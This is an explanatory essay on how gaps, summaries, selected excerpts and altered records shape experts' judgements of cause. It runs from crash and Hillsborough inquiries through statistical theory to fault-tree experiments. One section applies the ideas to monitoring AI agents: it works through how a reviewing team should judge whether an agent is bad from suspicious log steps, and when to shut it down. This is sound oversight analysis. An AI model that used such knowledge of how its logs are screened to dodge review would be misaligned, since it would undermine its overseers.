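# How incomplete or summarised records change expert judgements of cause

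## Judging causes after the event, and how records fall short

At Denver Health, a public hospital in Colorado, one doctor advised on each of 47 patients from a colleague's spoken description while a second examined the patient and read the full record, and the two gave different advice in 26 cases, according to *Prospective comparison of curbside versus formal consultations* (2013). Those doctors were advising on patients still in their care. Coroners, accident investigators and hospital review committees work in the other direction: they start from the outcome and reason back to what brought it about. Their stated conclusion is a causal verdict, and the exercise of reaching one from records, after the outcome, is a retrospective assessment. (A conclusion about whether a treatment works in general also counts as a causal verdict.)

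The record is everything stored about a case: notes, test results, recordings, data and messages. Few experts read all of it. Many work from a summary, which is a shorter text that a person or machine wrote from the record, or from an excerpt, which is a verbatim part of it. Sometimes a fuller record turns up later that adds to the earlier version but may still have gaps.

### Three questions

An expert with such a file may have to say what happened, what caused it, or whether anyone could have avoided it. The crash of a Jeju Air jet at Muan airport in South Korea on 29 December 2024, which killed 179 people, shows how these questions differ. Experts can largely establish what happened from recordings and wreckage. The cockpit voice recorder captured the crew announcing a go-around at 8:58:20 and the sound of birds hitting the aircraft six seconds later. The jet then landed on its belly,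 overran the runway and struck a concrete embankment. Judging what caused the deaths also requires estimating what would have happened under different conditions. Investigators simulated the landing without the embankment and estimated that the jet might have slid about 770 metres and stopped, and that everyone on board might have lived.

These interim findings also bear on whether the deaths could have been avoided. A member of parliament obtained them, and Sing Tao Headline's *济州航空空难｜黑盒揭班机遇非一般鸟击 机师喊「重飞」6秒即撞5万只巴鸭* (2026) reported them. The embankment did not comply with the rules. It is harder to blame anyone for the birds, because a snowstorm the day before had driven some 50,000 Baikal teals south and the airport's published flight information did not list the species. So even if the deaths required both the birds and the embankment, only the embankment was clearly something somebody could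 have changed beforehand.

Courts usually decide cause with a "but for" test, which asks whether the outcome would have occurred without a given factor. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, by the statisticians Dawid and Musio (2021), discusses the case of Juanita, who took 80 mg of the cholesterol drug Lipitor daily for three years and developed diabetes. If nobody knew whether she had taken the drug, a pharmacy receipt could settle the question. Dawid and Musio call this kind of inquiry into what happened backcasting. But even if everyone agrees that she took the drug and developed diabetes, whether the drug caused the diabetes is still open, because the answer depends on what would have happened if she had not taken it, which nobody can observe.

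The expert also has to choose an alternative to compare with what happened, such as Juanita taking no Lipitor, taking 40 mg, or stopping after two years. If the outcome is death, the expert must also specify a time, because everyone dies eventually. In the lawsuit from which Dawid and Musio took the case, general causation (can Lipitor cause diabetes?) was separate from specific causation (did it cause this woman's diabetes?). The court left general causation open only for the 80 mg dose, and held that the plaintiffs in the test cases could not establish specific causation.

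Better data reduce the uncertainty about what caused an individual case but do not remove it. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (Musio and Dawid, 2023) describes an invented trial in which 30 of 100 vaccinated people develop myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, compared with 12 of 100 unvaccinated people. About 12 of the vaccinated people would have fallen ill without the vaccine, so at most 12 of the 30 cases would have occurred anyway. The vaccine therefore caused at least 18 of the 30, and the probability that it caused any one person's illness is at least 0.6. But the vaccine might have protected all 12 of the people who would otherwise have fallen ill, in which case it caused all 30 cases and the probability is 1. Even a trial a thousand times larger could not settle which is true, because nobody is ever both vaccinated and unvaccinated.

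The general lower bound on the probability of causation is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. Here RR is 2.5. When RR is above 2, the probability of causation is more than one half, which civil courts often accept as enough, but an RR below 2 does not show that the probability is under one half. The probability that an exposure caused an illness can also be very different from the risk of illness after the exposure. Using Nordic data on a real Covid-19 vaccine, Musio and Dawid put a 20-year-old man's risk of myocarditis after vaccination at about 3 in 10,000. If such a man did develop myocarditis after vaccination, they put the probability that the vaccine caused it at 0.97 or more.

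Judging whether harm was avoidable means deciding what could have prevented it and whether those measures could fairly have been expected. A review committee at Maastricht University Medical Centre counted harm as preventable if, after a systematic analysis, it seemed in hindsight that certain measures could have prevented it. Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues studied that committee in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (2018), and complain that the field has no agreed definition. Two reviewers can agree on what happened and why, and still disagree about which measures it was fair to expect.

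### Four ways a record falls short

- Parts are missing. Both flight recorders on the Jeju Air jet stopped about four minutes before the impact, as TRT World's *South Korean crashed jet's black boxes stop recording before impact* reported.
- Somebody selected the parts. After the fatal crush at the Hillsborough football ground in Sheffield in 1989, South Yorkshire Police was selective in the evidence it put forward, according to the Independent Office for Police Conduct, or IOPC, the police watchdog for England and Wales.
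- Somebody compressed the whole into a summary. Engineers reduced their analysis of the foam that had struck the space shuttle Columbia to slides, and one slide left to the bottom the fact that the foam was, by their estimate, 640 times larger than the test pieces, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes.
- Somebody altered the content. South Yorkshire Police and its lawyers amended the accounts of 327 officers, almost one in four, before submitting them to the public inquiry, the IOPC established in the report of its *Hillsborough investigation*, which came out in December 2025.

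Selection and alteration overlap in practice. Cutting a sentence from an officer's account is selection, but it is also alteration because the document still passes as his full statement.

Gaps, summaries, selections and alterations differ in how easily an expert can notice them. When a recorder stops, investigators know which minutes are missing. The reader of a summary knows that it is a summary. But a selected file may look complete and an altered one may look authentic, so an expert can trust either without good reason. Investigators may rely on altered records even after learning of the changes. Senior officers of West Midlands Police, the force investigating the Hillsborough disaster, learned that South Yorkshire Police was amending accounts, but their force still used those accounts as primary evidence in its criminal investigation.

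The effect of a gap in the evidence on a judgement of cause depends on what is missing. Musio and Dawid show this with two variations on their vaccine example, in which the gap is in the group data the expert relies on. In the first, the vaccine acts only through an intermediate step that researchers can measure. An analyst who knows about that step can narrow the probability of causation from between 0.6 and 1 to between 0.60 and 0.76. An analyst who ignores it keeps the wider range, which is less precise but still correct. In the second, the analyst overlooks a background characteristic that affects both who is exposed and who falls ill, and arrives at a range of 0 to 0.47. The correct range is 0.71 to 1, so the two do not overlap. Treating the judgement as less certain is therefore enough for some gaps but not for others, and the expert often cannot tell which kind he has.

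### Reliability, validity and kappa

Reliability is how far different reviewers, or the same reviewer on two occasions, reach the same verdict on the same record. Validity is how far a verdict matches what happened. Verdicts can be perfectly reliable and still have no validity. For example, if a summary omits a toxicology result, ten pathologists who read it may all attribute a man's death to heart disease when he died of an overdose.

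Raw agreement flatters reviewers when one answer is much commoner than the other, and researchers therefore usually report kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 deaths:

| | B: preventable | B: not preventable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: preventable | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: not preventable | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

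They agree on 5 + 85 deaths, an observed agreement of 0.90. But each of them calls only 10 deaths in 100 preventable. If they handed out those labels at random they would coincide on "preventable" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of cases and on "not preventable" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes a chance agreement of 0.82. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

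kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The modest 0.44 is consistent with the result a family or a hospital would care about, which is that the two reviewers agreed on five of the 15 deaths that at least one of them called preventable. Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If the reviewers had agreed on 45 preventable and 45 non-preventable deaths and disagreed on the same ten, observed agreement would still be 0.90, but chance agreement would fall to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.80. It is therefore risky to compare kappas between studies with very different mixes of cases.

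The same table shows that validity can be high even when reliability is not. Suppose the reviewers are right about all 90 deaths on which they agree. On each of the other ten they give opposite verdicts, so exactly one of them is wrong. They therefore make ten errors in 200 verdicts and are right 95 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. The table would look the same if both were wrong about all 90, so agreement between reviewers does not prove that their verdicts are correct.

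How consistently reviewers judge the same records depends on the question. The Maastricht committee reviewed 50 records of deceased patients a second time, without access to its earlier findings. Its two rounds agreed in 82 per cent of records on whether an adverse event (unintended harm from care) had occurred, with a kappa of 0.64. Agreement fell to 65 per cent, and kappa to 0.32, on whether the harm was preventable. The rounds matched in 21 of 22 cases on whether the event had possibly contributed to the death, but Klein and colleagues calculated no kappa for this question because the numbers in the cells were too small. The kappa calculated from their table is exactly zero, because the committee answered yes every time in the second round, and answering yes without reading the records would have matched the first round equally well.

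### What each study design can show

Researchers can give the same expert a growing amount of information and record the expert's judgement at each step. Because the person stays the same, differences in training or temperament cannot explain a change. However, the expert may be reluctant to revise the first judgement, and people also change their minds without new information. When the Maastricht committee reread the same records, it reversed its judgement of preventability in 8 of 23 cases. Researchers who attribute every revision to the fuller record will overstate its effect, so they need a comparison group of experts who reread only the original information.

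When different experts judge different versions of a record, as in Denver, no expert has an earlier verdict to defend. But differences in their verdicts may then come from the experts as well as the records. Random allocation, or a good number of experts on each version, can separate the two effects, but a single pair of doctors per patient is not enough.

Researchers can also measure reliability by having many reviewers judge the same record. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, asked medical specialists to read the case notes of patients who had died, and compared a five-point scale of preventability with a continuous one from 0 to 100. This method cannot expose a fault in the record itself, because every reviewer reads the same faulty record.

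In reopened cases, an inquiry or a court reconsiders an old verdict with a fuller record. These cases involve real stakes and real documents, but they are reopened only after someone doubts the first verdict, so they can't be used to estimate a general error rate. Besides the extra documents, the second panel usually knows the earlier verdict and can draw on years of argument about it.

Most of this work shares the difficulty that judgements can rarely be checked against an independently established answer. Judgements of cause can't be checked this way because, as Dawid and Musio explain, no one can observe what would have happened without the factor. For avoidability, Klein and colleagues say that no gold standard exists and that the committee's consensus has to serve as second best. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective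 case record review*, raised the same problem with a British government plan to rank hospitals on reviews of 2,000 deaths a year, since it is hard to establish that any one death was avoidable. Published estimates of the preventable share of hospital deaths range from 6 to 27 per cent, according to Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, and there is no independent standard for checking either end of that range.

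A fuller record may change an expert's judgement of cause without making it more accurate. Researchers can call the change a correction if the added material, such as a recording or a blood test, settles a factual question about what happened, or if they constructed the case themselves and know its cause. Otherwise, they can only compare the expert's judgement with that of a panel or an outside reviewer, which may also rest on an incomplete record.

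### What the log of an AI agent contains

Experts now also judge AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with limited human input. The record here is the log, which stores the system's inputs, steps and outputs in sequence. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide the log into these three parts in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. People usually read the log as a transcript, the readable record of one run.

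The agent's input is its instructions: the task and its constraints, the available tools, the conditions for stopping and any standing instructions to the model. These may come from the test's designers, the software wrapped around the model and the model's provider, so it can take some work to reconstruct exactly what the agent was given.

The run is a loop. At each step the model produces text, often including a chain of thought in which it reasons before it acts or answers. It then takes an action, such as running a program, searching the web or editing a file. The environment returns a result or an error message, which feeds into the next step. The loop may repeat a few times or several thousand.

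At the end, the agent's final submission is graded by fixed rules, software tests or another language model. Many published evaluations keep only the pass or fail grade, which is close to the shortest record possible. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to also include the grader's input, marking rules and decision, because a brittle matching rule can fail an agent that did the task properly.

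## What a summary can preserve, in theory

Most people would expect to reach a better judgement from an AI agent's complete log than from its pass or fail grade. Philosophers and statisticians have worked out when that expectation is right, and which summaries would work just as well as the full record.

### Total evidence and Good's proof

The starting point is the requirement of total evidence, which goes back to Rudolf Carnap's *On the application of inductive logic* (1947). As Schurz formulates it in *The requirement of total evidence*, people should base their degrees of belief on all the evidence they have. Carnap placed the rule in the methodology of induction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*. His logic gives the probability of a hypothesis on any body of evidence, and the rule specifies which body to use.

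*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retells an example that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published in 1931. A card from a pack of 52 lies face down, and the chance that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13. Somebody then notices a mark on its back, and knows that only one in five of the marked cards is a court card. Both 3/13 and 1/5 are correct given the evidence they are based on. The philosopher A. J. Ayer complained in 1957 that a purely logical view of probability gives no reason to prefer the estimate based on more evidence, here 1/5.

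The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a three-page note, whose argument a small invented case can show. A patient dies while connected to an infusion pump. The investigator thinks a pump fault 60 per cent likely and a dosing error 40 per cent likely, and must either replace the pumps or retrain the staff. The right remedy is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The pump's memory costs nothing to read. It would show an alarm in 90 per cent of pump faults and in 20 per cent of dosing errors, which gives these probabilities:

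| | Alarm in memory | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump fault | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Dosing error | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

An investigator who ignores the memory has to choose one row and keep it in both columns, and the better row is worth 0.60. An investigator who reads it can choose the larger entry in each column, which is worth 0.54 + 0.32 = 0.86. Since the reader is free to choose the same row both times, reading can never have the lower expected value, whatever numbers stand in the table. Good's proof is the same observation in general form:

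Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k)

Here j stands for an available act and k for the possible contents of the record. The quantity f(j,k) is the value of act j summed over the hypotheses, with each hypothesis weighted by the joint probability that it is true and the record contains k. The two sides are equal only if the same act is best whatever the record contains.

The guarantee applies to the expected result, as the investigator judges it before reading the memory, not to each individual case. In six cases out of a hundred, the pump is at fault but the memory shows no alarm, so reading it turns a correct decision into a wrong one. A fuller record can therefore mislead even a perfect reasoner, although here it corrects 32 decisions for every six it makes wrong.

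Good anticipated the objection that he had defended only gathering new evidence, whereas Carnap's rule concerns evidence people already have. According to Torsell, Good replied that consulting the evidence one already has is itself an observation, so the proof covers it as long as it takes negligible effort. An expert who has read the summary and has the whole file on the desk is in this position.

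Others had reached similar results earlier. Ramsey's *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a two-page note written in the 1920s and published in 1990, contains a version of the proof. Hosiasson's 1931 paper contains two, one of which extends the result from expected gains to actual ones. If the probabilities that guide a series of bets match the actual frequencies, a bettor with more information will gain at least as much over the series as one with less.

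### What the proof assumes

Skyrms states the assumptions explicitly in *The Value of Knowledge*. Looking must not change what one is looking at, as it does when a film character lights a match to make sure it is dry, or when an engineer can test a broken part only by destroying it. The reasoner must also be certain of updating correctly afterwards and then choosing the best act. The evidence need not be certain, however. Skyrms credits Paul Graves with extending the theorem to observations that only make something more probable, such as an indistinct voice on a recording.

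Ahmed and Salow describe a harder case in *Don't Look Now*. An unmarked clock has one hand with 60 possible positions, and an observer can judge the hand's position only to within one on either side. The observer may pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the position is odd, or 60 cents for one that returns a dollar if it is even. Suppose the hand is at 53. A glance narrows it to 52, 53 or 54, and because two of these are even, the observer now thinks even is 67 per cent likely and buys the losing bet. A glance leads to the losing bet at every position, so anyone who knows the set-up should refuse to look.

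The example works only if observers cannot tell exactly what they have learned. If they knew that their evidence was "52 to 54", they could work out that the hand was at 53. Defenders of Good can insist that people always know what their evidence is, and Ahmed and Salow do not claim to settle the matter. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, regards the general conclusion as plainly false, while Wheeler relays the usual Bayesian defence that in every apparent exception the learning itself has some hidden downside. The clock problem seems minor for written records, because an expert can reread a page and check what is on it, though it could matter more for a blurred scan.

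### Summaries as degraded copies

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Multiplying the odds held before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom calls two signals equivalent if they give the same likelihood ratio for every pair of hypotheses, because an observer will then reach the same conclusion from either signal, whatever they believed before. A summary that preserves all these ratios is called a sufficient statistic.

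Whether a summary is sufficient depends on the question. In Musio and Dawid's invented vaccine trial, the counts of ill and healthy people in each group can replace the full list of participants for estimating the risk of illness in each group, but not for finding out whether the vaccine affected men and women differently.

The statistician David Blackwell generalised the comparison. He treated any source of evidence as an "experiment", which fixes how probable each observation is under each state of the world. In a paper for the Second Berkeley Symposium, he followed Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman in calling one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, its user can achieve everything that a user of the other can. Blackwell's theorem is that this holds exactly when the second experiment is a garbling of the first. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing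 Experiments* defines a garbling as a random transformation of the original observation. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) extended the equivalence to experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

A summary written from the record alone is a garbling of the record in this sense, even if its omissions are sensible and nothing in it is false. Suppose a clerk copies the reading from the pump's memory and gets it wrong one time in five, whatever the cause of death. With the memory itself, the probability of a pump fault is 87 per cent after an alarm and 16 per cent without one. With the clerk's copy, the probabilities are 78 and 36 per cent, and the expected value of the decision falls from 0.86 to about 0.72. In general, a more informative experiment spreads the resulting probabilities further apart, according to QuantEcon.

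An ideal reader has no reason to prefer a summary to the full file if the summary draws only on that file. But if the person who wrote the summary also spoke to the nurse on duty, the summary may contain information that the file lacks.

Often, neither of two summaries of the same record is better for every purpose. If one lists a patient's drugs and doses and the other lists pulse and temperature, the first will be better for detecting an overdose and the second for detecting an infection. Blackwell showed that when there are only two hypotheses, one source is better than another exactly when it gives no more misses at any given rate of false alarms. *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order* (Chen, 2025) ranks more pairs by requiring the better source to be at least as useful only in choices between two actions and in combinations of such choices.

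A pass/fail grade is an extreme garbling. It is sufficient for determining whether an agent failed the test, but not why. If a bad plan, a crashed tool or a brittle grading rule would each have made a "fail" grade certain, the likelihood ratio between any two of these explanations is 1, and the grade doesn't help an expert choose among them. The last error message in the log might well distinguish the crashed tool from the other two.

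### A missing cause

A summary can also lead an expert to a definite answer that the fuller record would overturn. Suppose that causes A and B are each present in 10 per cent of cases, independently. Either one is enough to produce the effect, and nothing else does. The effect then occurs in 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 per cent of cases. Among those cases, the probability that A was present is 0.10 / 0.19, or about 0.53.

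If the fuller record shows that B was present, the probability of A falls back to 0.10. B already accounts for the effect, so the effect is no longer a reason to suspect A. If the record shows that B was absent, A is certain.

An expert whose summary does not mention B, and who has no idea why, should stay at 0.53. The mistake is to assume that B was absent from the case because the summary omits it. A panel of pathologists without the toxicology result could become sure of heart disease in this way, when the correct probability given the result might have been one in ten.

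Even complete information about A and B may not produce the kind of verdict a court wants. Both causes were present in about 5 per cent of the cases where the effect occurred. In those cases, neither cause passes the "but for" test, because the other would have produced the effect anyway.

### How the excerpt was found

How much weight an expert should give an excerpt depends on how it was chosen. Suppose that suspicious-looking steps make up 0.2 per cent of a benign AI agent's steps and 1 per cent of a bad agent's, and that the steps are independent. Before seeing any evidence, the expert thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent is bad, or odds of 1 to 9.

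If someone draws one step at random and it looks suspicious, the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.2 = 5. The odds become 5 to 9, and the probability about 36 per cent.

Now suppose that someone searched 1,000 steps for a suspicious one and shows the expert a single example. The expert learns only that the search succeeded. A search would almost always succeed with a bad agent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is more than 0.9999), but it would also succeed with a benign agent about 86 per cent of the time (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰). The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.16, and the probability that the agent is bad rises to about 11 per cent.

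Under these assumptions, the number of suspicious steps in the full log is a sufficient statistic for telling a benign agent from a bad one. A benign agent would produce about two suspicious steps in 1,000, and a bad one about ten.

| What the expert knows about the suspicious step | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the agent is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Someone drew it at random | 5 | 36% |
| Someone searched 1,000 steps and found at least one | 1.16 | 11% |
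| It is the only one in 1,000 | 0.0016 | 0.02% |
| It is one of ten in 1,000 | about 3,400 | 99.7% |

The excerpt could be identical in all four rows. If it is the only suspicious step in the log, the full record almost clears the agent. Besides checking that the excerpt is genuine, an expert should find out how many steps somebody searched and how many others looked like this one.

### Balance and weight

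In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the balance of the evidence from its weight. The balance is how far the evidence favours one side, and it determines the probability. The weight is the total amount of relevant evidence. A witness who contradicts all the others may lower the probability, but her testimony still adds to the weight.

"Weight" has since acquired a second meaning. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, Good (1950) works with the logarithm of the odds, to which each piece of evidence adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. In base 10, the randomly drawn step has a weight of 0.70 and the step from the search has a weight of 0.06. Evidence against a hypothesis offsets evidence for it in such a sum, whereas Keynes's weight grows with both.

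Karl Popper's paradox of ideal evidence shows why one might want to measure the weight of evidence as well as probability. Before anyone has tossed a coin, a person may give heads a probability of one half. After a million tosses, half of them heads, the probability is still one half, although the person now knows a great deal about the coin. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes’s 'Weight of arguments'*, develops a suggestion by Henry Kyburg for capturing this difference by letting probabilities be ranges. The probability of heads might be a very wide range before the tosses and a narrow one around one half after them, and a narrower range means greater weight.

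Keynes assumed that new relevant evidence always increases the weight of an argument. *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* recounts Jochen Runde's objection that new evidence can reveal how limited the existing evidence is. An expert with a 300-page file might receive one more page and find that it is an index to 40 documents he has never seen. The natural reply is that "weight" covers both the amount of evidence, which has gone up by a page, and the expert's estimate of how complete the file is, which has gone down.

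Keynes was unsure how the weight of evidence should affect a decision, and called the question "highly perplexing". Ramsey's and Good's proofs partly answer it. If nothing more can be learned, an expert who wants the best expected result should treat a 60 per cent probability the same way whether it comes from a thin file or a thick one. The difference matters while the expert can still request more records, because a thin file leaves more to learn.

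### Reading silence as bad news

So far, the expert has not known why something was missing. If an interested party controls the record, the gap may itself be evidence. Milgrom imagined a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them, but cannot misreport them. The salesman can show data at no cost, and the buyer can tell when he is withholding some. Milgrom concluded that the buyer will assume the worst about anything missing, so the salesman's best response is to show everything.

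Suppose that products have verifiable grades from 1 to 5, all equally common, and that buyers at first assume an undisclosed grade is an average 3. Sellers with a 4 or 5 will then disclose. The remaining undisclosed grades average 2, so sellers with a 3 disclose as well. That lowers the average to 1.5, so sellers with a 2 also disclose. Only sellers with a 1 are left, so buyers can infer that any undisclosed grade is a 1.

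By this argument, a person who is trying to incriminate the agent, and who can freely show every suspicious step, would show all of them. So if the excerpt shows only one, the expert should suspect that the log contains only one, which would make the excerpt strong evidence that the agent is benign.

The weak point in this argument is its assumption that the expert knows what information the other side has. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* concludes that the chain of disclosures stops working when the sender may not know the facts either. A hospital that produces no test result may be hiding a bad one, or it may never have run the test.

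A milder version of Milgrom's conclusion is defensible. Suppose half of all results would count against the hospital, and it hands over only the favourable ones. If it always runs the test, an expert who receives no result can be certain that the truth is unfavourable. If it runs the test 70 per cent of the time, receiving no result raises the probability of an unfavourable truth from 50 to 77 per cent, and if it runs the test only 20 per cent of the time, to 56 per cent. The lack of a result still counts against the hospital, but how much depends on whether the test was run, which an expert can sometimes check in a laboratory's register.

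Milgrom's argument has other conditions too. It assumes that the salesman cannot alter the data, so it does not apply to the officers' accounts that South Yorkshire Police amended after Hillsborough. Nor does it apply to the last four minutes missing from the Jeju Air recorders, unless someone chose to stop the recorders. It also assumes that the buyer is as suspicious as the theory requires, which experiments on selective disclosure can test.

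### Evidence one knows of but has not seen

Experts often know that more evidence exists without knowing what it contains or having reason to think anyone is withholding it. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls this the problem of unpossessed evidence. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' discussion of his *Knowing Our Limits*, controversial questions usually have a lot of evidence on both sides, and a person who is not a serious expert has probably missed some that counts against their view. Unless they have a reason to discount that evidence, they should be less confident.

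One of Ballantyne's arguments concerns the fairness of the evidence a person has. By his definition, which Milburn quotes in *Unpossessed evidence*, a sample is fair if the process that produced it gave every possible sample of that size the same chance. In the earlier example, the randomly drawn step meets this standard, but the step from the search does not.

Milburn objects that missing most of the evidence is no reason to expect it to contradict what one has already seen. A philosopher who knows that heavy smoking is linked to lung disease has read almost none of the medical research, but she has no reason to think that the rest would change her mind. The example of causes A and B supports him. The unseen page about B would move the probability of A to either 0.10 or 1, and the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, is the 0.53 the expert started with. Skyrms derives the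 general result that, for anyone who trusts what he is about to learn, today's probability equals the expected value of tomorrow's. So an expert who knows only that an unread page exists has a reason to read it, but no reason to change the verdict beforehand.

Ballantyne's worry still applies when the expert knows something about the missing part. Milburn accepts that there is a real problem and attributes it to respectable counter-evidence. With a case file, the expert might know that a competent colleague has seen the rest and disagrees, or that a lawyer chose the pages. The expert could use either fact to decide which way to adjust.

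Goldberg's *Unpossessed evidence revisited* distinguishes knowledge from justification. The best-known thought experiments on the subject, by Gilbert Harman, were meant to show only that unseen evidence can deprive a person of knowledge. On that reading, a coroner who reasons properly from an incomplete file may reach a justified, and even true, verdict without knowing the cause of death.

### Readers who make mistakes

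The theorems of Good and Blackwell assume a reader who takes in everything without effort and never misjudges what it means. Ahmed and Salow cite John Geanakoplos, who traced failures of Good's theorem to people taking a signal at face value, forgetting things, thinking wishfully, refusing to revise their beliefs or lacking imagination.

Ignoring how excerpts were selected is enough to make a team's decisions worse. Suppose a team shuts down any agent that it considers at least 30 per cent likely to be bad. With no excerpts, it would put every agent at 10 per cent and shut down none. Now suppose someone searches 1,000 steps of each agent and sends the team a suspicious step if there is one. If the team treats each of these steps as a random draw, it will put the agent at 36 per cent, and it will shut down about 86 of every 100 benign agents along with nearly all the bad ones. The correct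 figure was 11 per cent, which is below the threshold, so by its own standard the team would have done better without the excerpts. Added information can harm real experts' judgements in other ways too.

At a minute a step, an expert would need almost 17 hours to read a 1,000-step log, so an expert with only one afternoon has to skip part of it or rely on a summary. If the only question is whether the agent is bad or benign, and the steps are independent, an accurate count of suspicious steps would be as useful as reading all 1,000.

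## Experiments on missing and one-sided information

An ideal reader of an incomplete file reserves some probability for causes the file does not mention and allows for how someone chose its contents. Psychologists and economists have tested how far people do this. Most of their participants were students or online volunteers, but some were car mechanics and doctors.

### A fault tree with missing branches

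Engineers use fault trees to work out how a complicated system might fail. Each tree starts from the failure and branches into groups of causes, and then into specific faults. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) drew one for a car that will not start, then removed branches to see whether people would allow for the missing causes.

The full tree had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh branch covered "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each of the seven branches. Two other groups received pruned trees with only three of the six main branches plus "all other problems". Every group's instructions included a warning that the named branches probably did not cover all the possibilities.

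Students with the full tree attributed 19.5 per cent of failures to the starting system, 14.4 to the ignition, 5.1 to mischief and 7.8 to all other problems. In a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, "all other problems" should therefore receive the sum of these figures, 46.8 per cent. Students who saw that tree gave it only 14 per cent. They spread the missing share over the remaining branches, so the battery received 43.2 per cent, compared with 26.4 in the full tree.

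Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report these figures in *Facts vs. Fears*, along with the results for professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

| Participants | Branches removed | "All other problems", full tree | "All other problems", pruned tree | Value it should have reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
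| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which may slightly understate the difference. With the same branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing share into "all other problems", compared with 16 per cent for the students. But the groups were small, with 13 mechanics seeing the full tree and 16 the pruned one. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* describes a similar pattern, in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased than people who knew less, but still allowed too little for the missing branches.

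The 46.8 per cent is what other students believed, and nobody counted real starting failures, so the experiment cannot show which group was closer to the truth. It does show that people's estimates of cause depended heavily on which causes were drawn in the tree. In a second study, people with a pruned tree also judged a starting failure of any kind to be less likely.

Real analyses can also omit a branch. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables controlling several safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems. An analyst who had treated the five as independent would have missed this shared cause of failure.

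Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, distinguish three possible reasons why people assign too little probability to the "all other" branch. They may not think of the ignition when nothing on the page mentions it. They may be unsure where a fault belongs, and put an ignition problem under the battery. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. This trust is often sensible. A doctor reading a colleague's summary can usually assume it covers the important diagnoses, and the assumption fails only if the colleague was careless or somebody has since cut the text.

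### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory around results like these in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. In ordinary probability theory, an event has the same probability regardless of how it is described.

Each description has a level of support, s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is:

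P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose a coroner is judging whether a man died of a heart attack or of something else, and each description has a support of 4. She will judge a heart attack 50 per cent likely. If a colleague replaces "something else" with "a stroke, an overdose, a blood clot in the lung or something else", and the longer description has a support of 8, her estimate for a heart attack falls to 4/12, or about 33 per cent, even though there is no new evidence about the death.

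Tversky and Koehler call this listing of components "unpacking". Unpacking a hypothesis raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it. Under their theory, when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities should add up to 100 per cent. When there are more, and people judge each one separately against all the rest, the total should exceed 100 per cent, because "all the rest" remains packed each time. If people simply exaggerated whatever they were asked about, the total would exceed 100 per cent even with two possibilities.

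The effect was weaker when Tversky and Koehler asked for frequencies rather than probabilities. Asking how many cases in 100 have a given cause might therefore reduce the effect, but it doesn't eliminate it, since the fault-tree students were asked a question of that form and still showed the effect.

### Doctors and unlisted diagnoses

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on doctors and medical students. They first gave 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a 22-year-old woman with 12 hours of pain in her lower right abdomen, whose last period was four weeks earlier. Half the doctors, chosen at random, divided a probability of 100 per cent among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half used a list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory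 disease.

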